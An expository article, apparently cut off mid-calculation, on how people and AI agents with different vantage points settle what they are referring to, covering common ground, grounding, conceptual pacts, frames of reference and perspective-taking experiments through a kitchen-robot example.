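# How AI agents and people who see different parts of a situation can settle what they are referring to

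## What does it take for an agent and a person to mean the same thing?

Reference is the use of language to pick out a particular thing, such as a mug, a street or a file. The thing is the referent, and the words that pick it out are the referring expression. Two parties share a reference when both take the same expression to pick out the same referent. People who face the same scene usually manage this. It is harder for a person and an AI agent (a robot, or software that acts on someone's behalf) because they often have different vantage points. A vantage point is what a party can perceive or access from where it is. For a software agent, this includes the screens, files and logs available to it.

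Suppose Dana and a household robot face each other across a kitchen counter. Between them is a row of four mugs, which from Dana's left to her right are red, blue, white and green. A cereal box hides the red mug from the robot, and a toaster hides the green one from Dana. Dana therefore sees the red, blue and white mugs, and the robot sees the blue, white and green ones. She asks it to pass her "the mug on the left".

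Dana means the red mug, but her phrase could also fit three others. If the robot judges left from its own side and counts every mug in its camera image, it picks the green one. If it judges left from its own side but leaves out the mug Dana can't see, it picks the white one. If it judges left from Dana's side, it picks the blue one. That is the best answer its information allows, but it is still wrong, and the robot can't detect the mistake from its image.

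Five mismatches can cause this sort of trouble. In the simplest, one party can see something the other cannot, such as the red mug behind the box. Directions may also be reversed, since Dana's left is the robot's right. The two then need a shared frame of reference, which is a common standpoint for words like "left" and "right."

A difference in the number of candidates is harder to notice. Suppose the blue and green mugs both carry a company logo, and Dana asks for "the mug with the logo". From her side the phrase fits only one mug, so she has no reason to add anything, but the robot has two to choose from. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, illustrate the general problem with a wife who tells her husband that the door is open. Speakers rarely say which set of doors they have in mind, so he has to work that out before he can tell which door she means.

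Names can differ too. Dana calls the white mug "Grandad's", and the robot's inventory lists it as "ceramic cup, 300 ml". Both can see the mug, but neither would know what the other's name for it refers to. Finally, one party's information may be out of date. If the robot put the blue mug in the dishwasher while Dana was on the phone, her "blue mug on the counter" describes the kitchen as it was ten minutes ago. To work out what she means, the robot needs to keep track of what she has missed as well as where the mugs are.

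### Why it is not enough to see the same thing

A second camera on the ceiling, which Dana doesn't know about, would let the robot see the red mug too. But Dana would think the cereal box hides it from the robot, so if she is a considerate speaker, she would use "the mug on the left" to mean the leftmost mug she thinks the robot can see, which is the blue one. If the robot fetched the red mug because both of them can see it, it would bring the wrong one. The robot also needs to take into account what Dana knows about its view.

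In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), Clark and Marshall showed that the difficulty goes beyond that level. In their story, Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is playing at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Ann then asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. If only Ann has read the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film. If Bob has also read it and circled it in red, and Ann has seen his circle without his knowing, then both know the right film and Ann knows that Bob knows. But Bob will think Ann still has the old film in mind.

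In a further version, Ann marks the correction in blue pencil and secretly watches Bob find it. She now knows that he knows that she knows about the correction. But Bob doesn't know she is watching, so he can still conclude that Ann expects him to think of the old film. According to Clark and Marshall, one can keep constructing such versions forever by taking the last condition that Ann has met, writing down its counterpart for Bob, and inventing a scene in which Ann cannot tell whether the counterpart holds.

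Ann seems to need mutual knowledge in the technical sense that both parties know the fact, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls this endless series "common knowledge" and uses "mutual knowledge" only for the first level, where each party knows the fact.) The paradox is that if every level takes some time to check, no one could ever finish choosing a phrase, but people choose phrases like "the mug" in a second or two.

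Clark and Marshall allow that speakers sometimes check a few levels and stop, but doubt that this is the normal method. One reason for doubt is that even a few levels involve many propositions. By the count in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, four levels come to 30 propositions for two people, 120 for three and 340 for four. Another reason is that children of six to eight seem to use definite phrases correctly much of the time, although much older children struggle with thoughts about thoughts. In one study that Clark and Marshall cite, no more than half of the twelve-year-olds could cope with reciprocal thoughts two levels deep, and fewer than a third managed three levels. Clark and Marshall did not think this comparison was decisive, because the studies required children to talk explicitly about such thoughts, which is much harder than asking for a toy.

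### Convention and shared evidence

The philosopher David Lewis had run into the same regress in 1969, while trying to explain what a convention is. He started from coordination problems, which Thomas Schelling had described a few years earlier. In one such problem, two people must meet in New York but have not agreed on a place and cannot communicate. Each should go where the other will go, but where the other goes depends on where they expect the first to go, and so on.

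Dana's request contains a small problem of this type. She and the robot can each reckon "left" from her side or from the robot's. Give both a payoff of 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they do not:

| | Robot uses Dana's left | Robot uses its own left |
|---|---|---|
| **Dana uses her own left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Dana uses the robot's left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two of the four combinations succeed, and they are equally good, so each party has to choose based on what it expects its partner to do. Once the pair has settled on one, either party would lose by switching alone. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that solves a recurring problem like this. People follow it because they expect others to, and that expectation is common knowledge among them. Word meanings are conventions in this sense. English speakers say "dog" and French speakers say "chien", and each word serves its own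 community equally well.

Dana and the robot share a convention for the word "mug", but no community has a standing rule for picking out the red mug behind this particular cereal box. Referring to a particular thing is therefore a new coordination problem nearly every time. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) treated it as a problem that partners solve jointly, by proposing and accepting descriptions.

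Lewis also had a way to keep the regress finite. Two people have common knowledge of a fact if there is some state of affairs, the basis, that meets three conditions:

1. Both have reason to believe that the basis holds.
2. The basis indicates to both that both have reason to believe that it holds.
3. The basis indicates the fact to both.

If the two reason alike, every further level follows from these conditions, and neither has to work through the levels. Lewis called the series "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning", and Clark quotes this approvingly in *Common ground* (1996). Clark restates the conditions in terms of "having information", which covers knowing, believing and assuming. This looser wording is useful here because we can apply it to a robot without first deciding whether a robot knows anything.

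Clark and Marshall answered their own paradox by asking what people use as a basis for mutual knowledge. In their model case, Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each looks at the candle and sees the other looking. Ann needs to assume only that Bob is looking at the same time as she is, that he is paying attention, and that he would draw the same conclusions. She can then treat the candle as mutually known in a single step. The candle becomes part of their common ground, which is what both know or assume and take each other to know or assume.

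Other bases give weaker evidence, and the weaker the evidence, the more a speaker has to assume. Applied to the kitchen, the scheme of Clark and Marshall looks like this:

| Basis | Example | What Dana has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Both are looking at it now | Dana moves the box, and she and the robot look at the red mug | The robot is attending at the same moment and reasons as she would |
| Both could look at it | The blue mug is in plain view, but the robot is facing the sink | The same, and the robot can find the mug |
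| Both looked at it before | The mug they washed together this morning | The same as for looking now, and the robot can recall the mug |
| Earlier talk | "I bought a mug yesterday", and later "the mug leaks" | The robot attended to the first remark, understood it and can recall it |
| Association | "The handle is loose", said of that mug | The same as for earlier talk, and the robot has the information that mugs have handles |
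| Community membership | "The mug with Einstein on it" | Both belong, and take each other to belong, to a community where everyone knows Einstein's face |

Potential common ground is what two parties could share, for instance because both can see it, but have not yet established as shared. A blue mug that the robot has not yet looked at is one example. A speaker can refer to it right away, because saying "this blue mug here" prompts the robot to turn and look.

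Clark and Marshall could assume Bob's attention and reasoning almost without question because he was a person. Ann would doubt that he had noticed the candle only if she suspected he was hypnotised or very nearsighted. These assumptions are much less safe with a robot. Its camera may point straight at the red mug while its software misses the mug or labels it a bowl, and Dana cannot tell from across the counter. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) similarly conclude from earlier work on human pairs that partners need a shared understanding of what they see, which access to the same view does not guarantee.

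Community membership is an even less reliable basis for common ground. The entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science argues that the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with people is that of English speakers, so a nuclear physicist has to wonder whether it will understand talk of leptons. This worry remains even if the model has learned a great deal of physics, because it concerns what a person can safely presume. The entry also argues that chatbots can build only limited common ground from personal experience because they have no biography. That seems less compelling for an agent that keeps records. A log of this morning's washing-up could partly substitute for a memory of it, provided Dana knows that the log exists.

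Some philosophers doubt that the regress is a problem of processing time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), a finite mind can represent an endless series compactly, as the phrase "for all n" does, without checking its members one at a time. It remains an open question whether anyone holds infinitely many beliefs. Lewis's version avoids this question because his series consists of reasons to believe, and people have many reasons for beliefs they never form. Another school takes common ground to consist of commitments between the parties and makes no claim about what goes on in their heads. This view is attractive for work on AI agents because if the robot answers "the red one, okay", it has committed to the red mug, and Dana can hold it to that whatever its inner states are like.

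### Well enough for what?

Even with a good basis, each party can only estimate what the two share. Clark imagines standing on a beach with his son and a shell. Clark thinks they both take it for a snail shell, and his son thinks they both take it for a conch. Neither notices the mismatch until Clark later mentions the snail shell and his son asks, "What snail shell?"

People guard against this by grounding, the back-and-forth through which they establish that they understand each other well enough. (AI researchers also use "grounding" for linking words to images, a different process called perceptual grounding.) Since understanding is never perfect, the process needs a stopping point. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, place it where the partners mutually believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes. Clark and Brennan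 (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this the grounding criterion and argue that it should change with the partners' goals.

The criterion is low when a robot is picking up a mug, because a mistake takes only a few seconds to correct. If the robot reaches for the blue mug, Dana can see the mistake from where its arm is going and say "no, the red one, behind the box".

Now suppose she asks for "the tablets on the left", and the cabinet holds two boxes of the same drug, one with 5 mg tablets and one with 50 mg tablets. The boxes look alike from where she stands, so she can learn little from watching the arm, and a mistake she misses could harm her. The robot should read out the name and strength from the label and wait for her to confirm them. People do much the same when exact content matters. Clark and Brennan describe speakers who spell out names or give an address in short instalments,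 and they report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. Personal stakes matter too. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that someone who hates waiting alone in a public place will want strong evidence that a friend has understood the arrangement.

The two parties may also need different amounts of evidence before they accept that they mean the same thing. Clark and Brennan give the example of a father who keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood an instruction long after the child is satisfied. Dana may feel sure of her tablets while the robot, with two similar boxes in view, has grounds to check again. But its checks have to use the right evidence. Poelitz and colleagues warn that a language model can repeat its partner's words, or show other outward signs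 of grounding, without any shared plan or goal behind them. If the robot says "the 5 mg box" just because Dana has said it, she learns only that it heard her. The robot has to take the words from the label to tell her which box it is holding.

Researchers study such exchanges under controlled conditions with the reference game, in which one player, the director, describes a target and another, the matcher, must pick it out from several candidates. Clark and Brennan trace the design to experiments that Krauss and Weinheimer published in the 1960s. Because the experimenter decides what each player sees and knows, the game can reproduce any of the mismatches in Dana's kitchen.

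## How do people settle a reference when they cannot see the same things?

For a long time, philosophers and psychologists treated referring as something a speaker does alone. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, start from the philosopher John Searle's version of this view, in which a speaker refers to a dog by using an expression intended to pick out the dog for the listener. This is hard for a speaker who cannot see what the listener sees. When Dana says "the mug on the left", she may not know that the robot could interpret the phrase in three other ways, but she can say it and see how the robot responds.

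In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) based their account on the listener's ability to respond. They called the older view a "literary model" because it suits a writer whose readers are far away and can't answer back. In conversation, the listener can nod, frown or interrupt while the speaker is still talking, so the speaker's first description only needs to be a proposal.

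### Proposing and accepting a description

The cycle begins when one partner describes the thing she means. She assumes that the other is listening, that he can see the thing as fitting the description, and that the description is enough to single it out, given what they already share. He can then accept the description, either by saying so or by letting the conversation move on. He can also reject it, or postpone judgment with a hesitant "okay" that invites her to say more.

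If he does not accept the description, one of them has to revise it. A repair corrects the description, an expansion adds to it, and a replacement substitutes a different one. The partners then judge the new version in the same way, and continue until they both accept one.

In the kitchen, the robot might answer Dana's request with "The blue one?", which offers a replacement. Dana says "No, the red one behind the cereal box". The robot leans around the box, finds a red mug and asks "With the chipped handle?", which is an expansion. Dana says yes, and the robot picks it up. Neither of them had to work out beforehand what the other could see.

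Clark and Brennan argue that some evidence of understanding needs no separate acceptance. Otherwise, every "okay" would need an "okay" of its own, and so on forever. If Dana asks a question and gets a fitting answer, the answer shows how the other party understood the question and also moves the conversation forward. Continued attention works similarly.

However, this evidence can mislead, because a listener who lets the conversation move on may have misunderstood without noticing, or may be pretending to understand. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that listeners are under pressure to accept a reference, since objecting takes extra turns, may offend the speaker, and may make the listener look incompetent. Some therefore pretend to understand and hope to fill the gaps later.

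People have many grounding acts for moving through the cycle. These examples come mostly from recordings that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark and Brennan quote:

| Grounding act | Example |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging | "Okay", "uh huh" or a nod |
| Moving on | Answering a question in a way that fits it |
| Pointing | "You mean this one?", with a finger on a flower in a photograph |
| Redescribing | "Joe Wright you mean?", after a mention of "that young gentleman from the park" |
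| Trying out a description | "The small blue cap we talked about before?" |
| Giving instalments | "Take the spout", then a wait for "okay" before saying where it goes |
| Asking for clarification | "Putting a shoe on?", when "person putting a shoe on" was not enough |
| Expanding | "Kind of standing up?", added to a description of a man reading |
| Replacing | "The guy that's pointing to the left again?", in place of a longer description |
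| Repairing one's own words | "to the left, er, I mean, to the right" |
| Checking again | "You've got that one, right?", after the partner has already said "okay" |

### The tangram experiment

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observed the cycle under controlled conditions by having eight pairs of Stanford students play a reference game. An opaque screen separated the partners, who each had the same 12 cards. The cards showed tangrams, silhouettes made from seven simple shapes, and many of the figures looked vaguely like people. One partner, the director, had cards laid out in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to put her cards in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair played six rounds with the same figures in new orders, which took about 25 minutes in all.

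On the first trial, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second, it was "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and by the sixth it was "the ice skater". Across all pairs, directors went from 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure on the first trial to 8 words and about one turn on the last. Only 2% of the placements were wrong.

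The savings came largely from less negotiation. On the first trial, matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements, and directors or matchers checked again after an acceptance on 35%. By the sixth trial, these figures had fallen to 3% and 5%. The simplest exchange, in which the director names a figure and the matcher just accepts, rose from 18% of placements to 84%.

Elimination helped the directors shorten their descriptions, since the last card in a row hardly needs describing, but it was not the only reason the descriptions got shorter. On the first trial, descriptions shrank by an average of 4.6 words with each position. On the sixth trial, they shrank by only 0.4 words per position, although the number of remaining cards fell just as fast. By then the pairs had names that worked almost regardless of which other cards were left.

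Dale, Kirkham and Richardson (2011), in *The Dynamics of Reference and Shared Visual Attention*, tracked the eye movements of pairs doing a computerised version of the task and again found that they got faster from the first round to the third. But the tangram task is easier than Dana's kitchen in one important way, because the partners knew that their two sets of cards were identical even though they could not see each other's. They had to agree on how to see a figure, but never had to wonder whether their partner had it.

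### Why a rough description can be the cheaper one

The director could have tried to avoid this back-and-forth by spending longer on the first description. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that partners minimise the total work both of them do from the first attempt at a reference until they accept it. In older theories, speakers look for the shortest phrase that identifies the referent, and only the speaker's effort counts.

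An example with invented numbers shows how the two ideas differ. Suppose a full description of a tangram takes 20 words and always works. A rough one takes 6 words but fails half the time, and the pair then need another 20 words to identify the tangram. The rough description takes 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 16 words on average, so it is the better choice as long as it fails less than 70% of the time.

The speaker may not have a full description to give. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give three reasons why speakers start with an imperfect one: they may not have time to plan a better phrase without keeping the listener waiting, the phrase may be too complex to take in at once, or they may not know what their partner will understand. In the last case, trying a description will help more than thinking longer. Dana is often in this position, and the fastest way for her to learn what the robot can see is to use a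 phrase and find out whether it works.

The same principle explains why people prefer to correct their own mistakes. A speaker can fix a slip within the same turn, whereas a listener's correction usually takes an extra turn and the speaker still has to accept it. It also explains why listeners rarely just say "What?" By asking something like "Putting a shoe on?", they show the speaker which part of the description needs work.

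The sum above assumes that the pair notice every failure and that a failure costs only words. Neither holds for Dana's tablets.

### Temporary agreements about names

Once a pair has settled on "the ice skater", they tend to keep it. Psychologists call this reuse of each other's words lexical entrainment. According to Galati and Brennan (2010), the speaker usually begins with a long, provisional description, and after the listener has accepted or modified it, the partners drop hedges such as "sort of" and shorten the phrase. By using the same term, partners can signal that they believe they are talking about the same thing and thinking of it in the same way.

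Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation*, tested whether people keep using a name they have settled on when a simpler one would do. Pairs of people matched pictures of everyday objects. When the set contained several shoes, partners settled on specific names such as "the loafer". The experimenters then changed the set so that it contained only one shoe. "The shoe" would now have been enough, but many speakers kept using the specific name, especially if they had used it often.

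Brennan and Clark concluded that the partners had formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of the object in a certain way. In another experiment, speakers who got a new partner after the names were established were less likely to keep the specific names than speakers who stayed with the same partner. This suggests that they treated the agreement as belonging to the pair. In the kitchen, Dana and her sister might find "Grandad's" an excellent name for the white mug, but Dana has no reason to expect a new robot to understand it.

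People who have made a pact to call an object by a certain name can also keep using that name when it is more detailed than the current scene requires. If a partner suddenly switches from "the loafer" to "the shoe", the listener may wonder whether there is a second shoe somewhere. An agent that always picked the shortest phrase that fits its camera image could cause such doubts even if it identified the object correctly.

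### Why hearing every word is not enough

If these names depend on what two people have worked out together, someone who only listens should understand them less well. Schober and Clark (1989) tested this in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers*. A director told a matcher how to arrange tangram figures, while a third person listened and tried to arrange the same figures. All three began as strangers with the same background information. The matchers placed the figures more accurately than the overhearers, even when the overhearers heard every word.

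Unlike overhearers, matchers could influence the conversation. If a description made no sense to a matcher, she could ask, and the director would try another. Once she understood, the two moved on, whether the overhearer was still lost or had understood two descriptions earlier. Matchers may also have paid closer attention because someone was relying on them, so collaboration may not explain the whole gap.

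An overhearer's disadvantage can grow over a conversation. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) explain that each understanding the partners accept becomes part of their common ground, and the speaker bases later references on it. An overhearer who did not understand what the first "ice skater" referred to therefore starts the next trial at a disadvantage. An AI model that reads a transcript of other people's work is in much the same position, even if the transcript is complete.

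### What a shared view changes

A speaker can also learn whether a description has worked by watching what the listener does. Early researchers studying video links missed this because they mostly showed partners each other's faces, which they found did little to help with tasks about objects. Later researchers showed partners the work itself.

*Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2004) describes mixed early results from sharing a view of the work. In a study by Fussell, Kraut and Siegel (2000), pairs repaired a bicycle much faster side by side than over an audio link. Adding a camera on the worker's head changed how they referred to parts but did not make them faster. The camera had a poor field of view and tended to slip, so the remote expert often lacked a useful picture. The paper also describes an experiment by Clark and Krych (2004) in which one person,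 the director, told another how to build a simple Lego model. Pairs were substantially faster when the director could see the partner building, and directors changed their descriptions mid-sentence in response to what the partner did.

Gergle and colleagues moved the task onto two computer screens to find out which part of a shared view matters. A Helper, who could see the finished puzzle, told a Worker how to assemble it from coloured blocks. The Helper saw the Worker's work area immediately, with a three-second delay, or not at all. The colours stayed the same for half of the 12 pairs and kept changing for the other half, so "the red one" might soon be orange.

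| Helper's view of the work area | Average time per puzzle | Worker and Helper's talk |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 52.3 seconds | Fewest words, and more use of "that one" and "there" |
| Three seconds late | 69.6 seconds | More words than with an immediate view |
| None | 76.7 seconds | Most words, and more statements such as "okay, I see" |

The immediate view cut the average time by about a third compared with no view, and it helped most when the colours were drifting. The delayed view was not reliably better than none. Three seconds is a long delay for a modern video link, and the study tested no shorter one, so its results don't show how late a picture can arrive and still be useful. They do show that the right information can be of little help if it arrives after the partners need it.

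The Workers adjusted their speech to what the Helper could see, which they knew before each trial, even though their own screens were the same in every condition. When the Helper had no view, the Workers said more, described the state of the puzzle after their moves and confirmed more often that they had understood. With a shared view, they could place a block and ask "Like that?"

A visible action is also better evidence of understanding than an "okay", because Workers may sincerely but wrongly believe they have understood an instruction.

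### The price of a question depends on the medium

The shared screen is one example of a broader pattern that Clark and Brennan describe. Media differ in whether partners share surroundings, see each other, hear each other, receive messages at once, can both send at the same time, keep their turns in order, can review earlier messages and can revise a message before sending it. These eight features affect eleven kinds of cost, from planning and producing an utterance to changing speakers and repairing mistakes. The same grounding act can therefore be cheap in one medium and expensive in another:

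| Grounding act | Where it is cheap | Where it is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "okay" at the right moment | Face to face or on the phone | In typed chat, where it may interrupt the other typist |
| Pointing | Face to face | On the phone or by email |
| Checking one step at a time | On the phone | In typed chat, and even more so by email |
| Perfecting a description first | By letter or email | In speech, where a long pause can suggest trouble |
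| Repairing a misunderstanding | In speech | By email, where the mistake may spread before anyone sees it |

Clark and Brennan discuss a study by Philip Cohen in which tutors explained how to assemble a pump. On the telephone, tutors typically got the student to identify a part ("now there's a little plastic blue cap") and waited for a "yep" before saying what to do with it. On a keyboard, they put the identification and the instruction into a single message. Typing and changing turns took more effort, so it made sense to check less often, even though misunderstandings were then likely to be more frequent and harder to repair.

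When an email gets no reply, the sender can't tell whether the other person missed it, ignored it, misunderstood it or chose not to answer. During a phone call, the speaker at least notices silence at once.

Effort is divided unevenly between a person and an AI agent. A language model can produce a long, careful description in seconds, but the person still has to read it. An agent that tried to save its own effort, or to minimise the number of turns, could easily increase the pair's total effort.

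### Agreement or habit?

All of this assumes that people keep some track of what their partners know and have accepted. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, argued that much of the coordination needs no such tracking. Hearing a word makes it easier to retrieve, so a matcher who has just heard "the ice skater" is likely to say it too. This effect, called priming, also applies to grammar. They proposed that alignment at one level encourages alignment at others, until both partners picture the situation similarly. They accepted that people can reason about a partner's knowledge, but thought that they mostly do so when the automatic process fails.

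The proposal is attractive because it explains how people converge so quickly and why they often do so without discussing it. In experiments that Garrod and Anderson reported in 1987, pairs who had to describe positions in a maze drifted towards the same way of describing them, usually without explicitly agreeing to.

Priming and pacts both predict that partners will reuse words, so we can't tell them apart by reuse alone. It is more useful to keep the words the same and change the partner. Brennan and Clark's speakers were less likely to keep saying "the loafer" with a new partner than with the same one, though they had practiced it just as much in both cases. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite work by Krauss and Weinheimer in which speakers shortened their repeated descriptions less when they spoke into a tape recorder. The speakers had heard themselves use the words, so if priming were the whole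 explanation, the absence of a listener should have made little difference.

*When conceptual pacts are broken* (Metzing and Brennan, 2003) reports comparable evidence from listeners. It compares two explanations of entrainment. People may simply associate an object with an expression they have heard before, or they may have an agreement with a particular partner. In the experiment, a speaker first established a name for an object with a listener. Later, either the same speaker or a new one used a different name. Listeners were slower to find the object when the original speaker changed the name than when a new speaker used the same unfamiliar name. Priming alone doesn't explain this difference, because the old name should have interfered equally in both cases.

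But when the speakers used the established name, listeners did about equally well with either speaker, as one would expect from a simple association. Ordinary memory might also produce some of the partner-specific effects, because a familiar face or voice can bring back the words that went with it. The evidence therefore counts against priming as a complete explanation, but priming could still play a large part in how people find their words so quickly.

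When partners see different things, the limits of priming matter more than its speed. Dana and the robot might both get used to saying "the left one" while each judges left from their own side of the counter. Repeating the phrase would make it easier for both of them to use, but they would still mean different mugs.

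## Whose viewpoint should a description take?

When Dana says "left", she leaves out something the robot needs, which is the side she is reckoning from. She could supply it in several ways. Suppose they clear the counter and put two identical white mugs on it, with a radio between them. Dana and the robot still face each other, and both can see everything. The window is at the end of the counter to Dana's left, the door is at the other end, and the radio faces the door. Dana wants the mug nearer the window, and she can describe it in four frames of reference:

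| Frame of reference | What Dana could say | When it stops being true |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | "The mug to the left of the radio, from where I am" | Dana walks round the counter |
| The robot's | "The mug to the right of the radio, from where you are" | The robot walks round the counter |
| The radio's | "The mug behind the radio" | Someone turns the radio round |
| The room's | "The mug on the window side of the radio" | Someone moves the mug or the radio |

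Levinson (1996), in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, sorts such phrases by how many things they relate. In what he calls an intrinsic frame, "behind the radio" relates two things, the mug and the radio, and the radio's own front and back fix the direction. In a relative frame, "to the left of the radio" relates the mug, the radio and a viewpoint, which may be the speaker's, the addressee's or someone else's. English lets speakers leave the viewpoint unsaid, so "behind the radio" is ambiguous. Dana could also use it for something on the far side of the radio from her.

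An absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north and south. The window serves a similar purpose in Dana's kitchen. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language that Levinson studied in southern Mexico, use an absolute frame even for small objects. If two cups are on a level table, they may ask for the "uphill" cup, meaning roughly the southern one, and they have no way to say "pass the cup to the left".

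This habit seems to extend beyond speech. Levinson and his collaborators asked people to memorise a row of model animals, then turn around and rebuild it on a second table. 95% of the Dutch participants consistently kept the animals heading towards the same side of their own bodies, while 75% of the Tzeltal speakers consistently kept them heading in the same compass direction. A robot with a map could easily use compass directions too, but Dana, who knows where her kitchen window is, may not know which way is north.

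### Which side people choose

Speakers can describe things with the least effort from their own viewpoint, but they often use another. Pyers, Perniss and Emmorey review the evidence in *Viewpoint in the Visual-Spatial Modality*, including experiments that Michael Schober published in 1993. Schober's speakers used a viewpoint other than their own between 29% and 81% of the time, depending on the circumstances. They were more likely to take the addressee's viewpoint when it differed from theirs by 90 or 180 degrees. They took it even more often when they recorded a message for an absent addressee, who could not ask what they meant.

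This fits the principle of least collaborative effort. If a real partner can quickly object to "left", the speaker can start with the easier description. When a robot leaves Dana a note about where it put her keys, she can't quickly ask what it meant, so it should describe the place as seen from where she will be standing.

Speakers also allow for what their partner finds difficult. Pyers and colleagues describe work by Mainwaring and others in which English and Japanese speakers were more likely to abandon their own viewpoint when the addressee didn't know the layout. The angle between the partners may matter too. In a study of 18 pairs, *The conversational partner's perspective affects spatial memory and descriptions* (2013) found that speakers used more partner-centred terms at an offset of 90 degrees and more self-centred ones at 135 degrees, where the mental rotation is more awkward.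 But Schober (1995), in *Speakers, addressees, and frames of reference*, found that the main difficulty was giving up one's own viewpoint at all, whatever the offset.

Listeners also vary. Duran, Dale and Kreuz (2011), in *Listeners invest in an assumed other's perspective despite cognitive cost*, found that many people interpreted ambiguous instructions from their partner's viewpoint even when this was harder for them, while others kept to their own. Loy (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, found that people kept to their own viewpoint more with a computer partner than with a human one, and more with a computer that seemed modern and capable than with one that seemed outdated. If Dana thinks her robot is clever, she may expect it to do the mental rotation and take its "left" to mean her left.

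A robot can't learn Dana's preferred viewpoint once and then rely on it. *Why speakers mix perspectives*, by Tversky, Lee and Mainwaring, points out that speakers often switch viewpoint within a description, and that switching may take no more effort than keeping the same one.

Signers have a more dependable solution. In many sign languages, signers show where things are by placing their hands in front of them. Pyers and colleagues asked pairs of signers in eight sign languages to describe pictures to each other. The signers nearly always showed left and right from their own side, and their partners nearly always reversed the layout and chose the correct picture. In a later experiment, hearing people who knew no sign language also gestured from their own side, but their partners did not reliably reverse the layout. The signers share a convention in Lewis's sense. Dana and her robot could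 adopt one too, such as "left" always meaning Dana's left.

### Do listeners leave out what the speaker cannot see?

Even if Dana and the robot agree on whose left to use, they may count different objects. Psychologists disagree about how well people allow for this. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) put a rack with 16 slots between a director and a listener. The director, an assistant following the researchers' script, couldn't see into some of the slots. In one arrangement, the listener could see three candles, but the director could see only the two larger ones, so when he asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the middle-sized one.

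The researchers tracked the eye movements of 20 listeners. When a hidden slot held an object that fitted the request, the listeners looked at it for 420 milliseconds on average, compared with 178 milliseconds when it held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. A hidden object that fitted the request also delayed their final look at the correct object by about 1.4 seconds. In 23% of these trials they reached for the hidden object, and in 17% they picked it up and moved it. In a second experiment, 40 listeners put the hidden objects in place themselves, so they could hardly have misunderstood which ones the director couldn't see. These listeners still reached for the hidden object in 20% of trials.

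Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners occasionally start from their own view and then use what they know about the speaker to correct themselves. They offered two explanations that fitted their data. Listeners might ignore the speaker's view until they need to correct a mistake, or they might assume from the start that the speaker is less likely to mean objects the speaker can't see, without ruling those objects out.

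Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) ran a similar task with geometric shapes. *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) describes theirs as one of several eye-tracking studies that suggest people are sensitive to a partner's perspective from the earliest moments of interpretation. Such early sensitivity counts against the idea that listeners use common ground only to correct mistakes, but it is compatible with the second explanation.

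The choice of objects may account for some of the remaining disagreement. In the Keysar experiment, the candle hidden from the director was the smallest of the three, so it fitted "the small candle" better than the one the director meant. Listeners had to reject the best match they could see, which is harder than choosing between two equally good matches.

Many researchers now ask how much weight people give to their own view and to their partner's. Hawkins and colleagues cite models by Heller and others in which people weigh both views at once, and roughly equal weights explain earlier results better than either view alone. Ryskin and Heller (2020) had the same people take turns as speaker and listener. Participants gave more weight to the speaker's view, whether they were speaking or listening. But Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025) report in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference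 in real-time language comprehension* that conflicting views still interfere with listeners' inferences as a sentence unfolds.

### How much effort is worth spending?

To explain why people give a partner's view only partial weight, Hawkins and colleagues propose that perspective-taking requires effort, and that how much effort is worth making depends on how much the partner is likely to make.

Their model starts with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. If a phrase fits only one object, this listener picks that object. If it fits two, the listener picks each half the time. A speaker who knows that her partner may see an object she can't then scores each possible phrase as follows:

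U(u; o, C) = Σ P(h) × log L(o | u, C + h) − cost(u)

- U is the usefulness of the phrase.
- u is the phrase, and o is the object the speaker means.
- C is the set of objects that both partners can see.
- h is an object that might be hidden from the speaker, and P(h) is the probability she gives it. The sign Σ means that she adds up the results for every possible h.
- L(o | u, C + h) is the probability that the literal listener picks o after hearing u, if h is there as well as the objects in C.
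- cost(u) is the effort of producing the phrase.

The logarithm is 0 when success is certain and becomes more and more negative as success becomes less likely.

Suppose Dana sees a single mug, which is blue, and a toaster hides part of the counter from her. She can say "the mug" or "the blue mug". The numbers here are invented:

| What the toaster hides | Probability | Chance of success with "the mug" | Chance of success with "the blue mug" |
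|---|---|---|---|
| A bowl | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| A mug of another colour | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Another blue mug | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The natural logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.69. If each word after "the" costs 0.05, the scores are:

- "The mug": (0.3 + 0.1) × (−0.69) − 0.05 = −0.33
- "The blue mug": 0.1 × (−0.69) − 0.10 = −0.17

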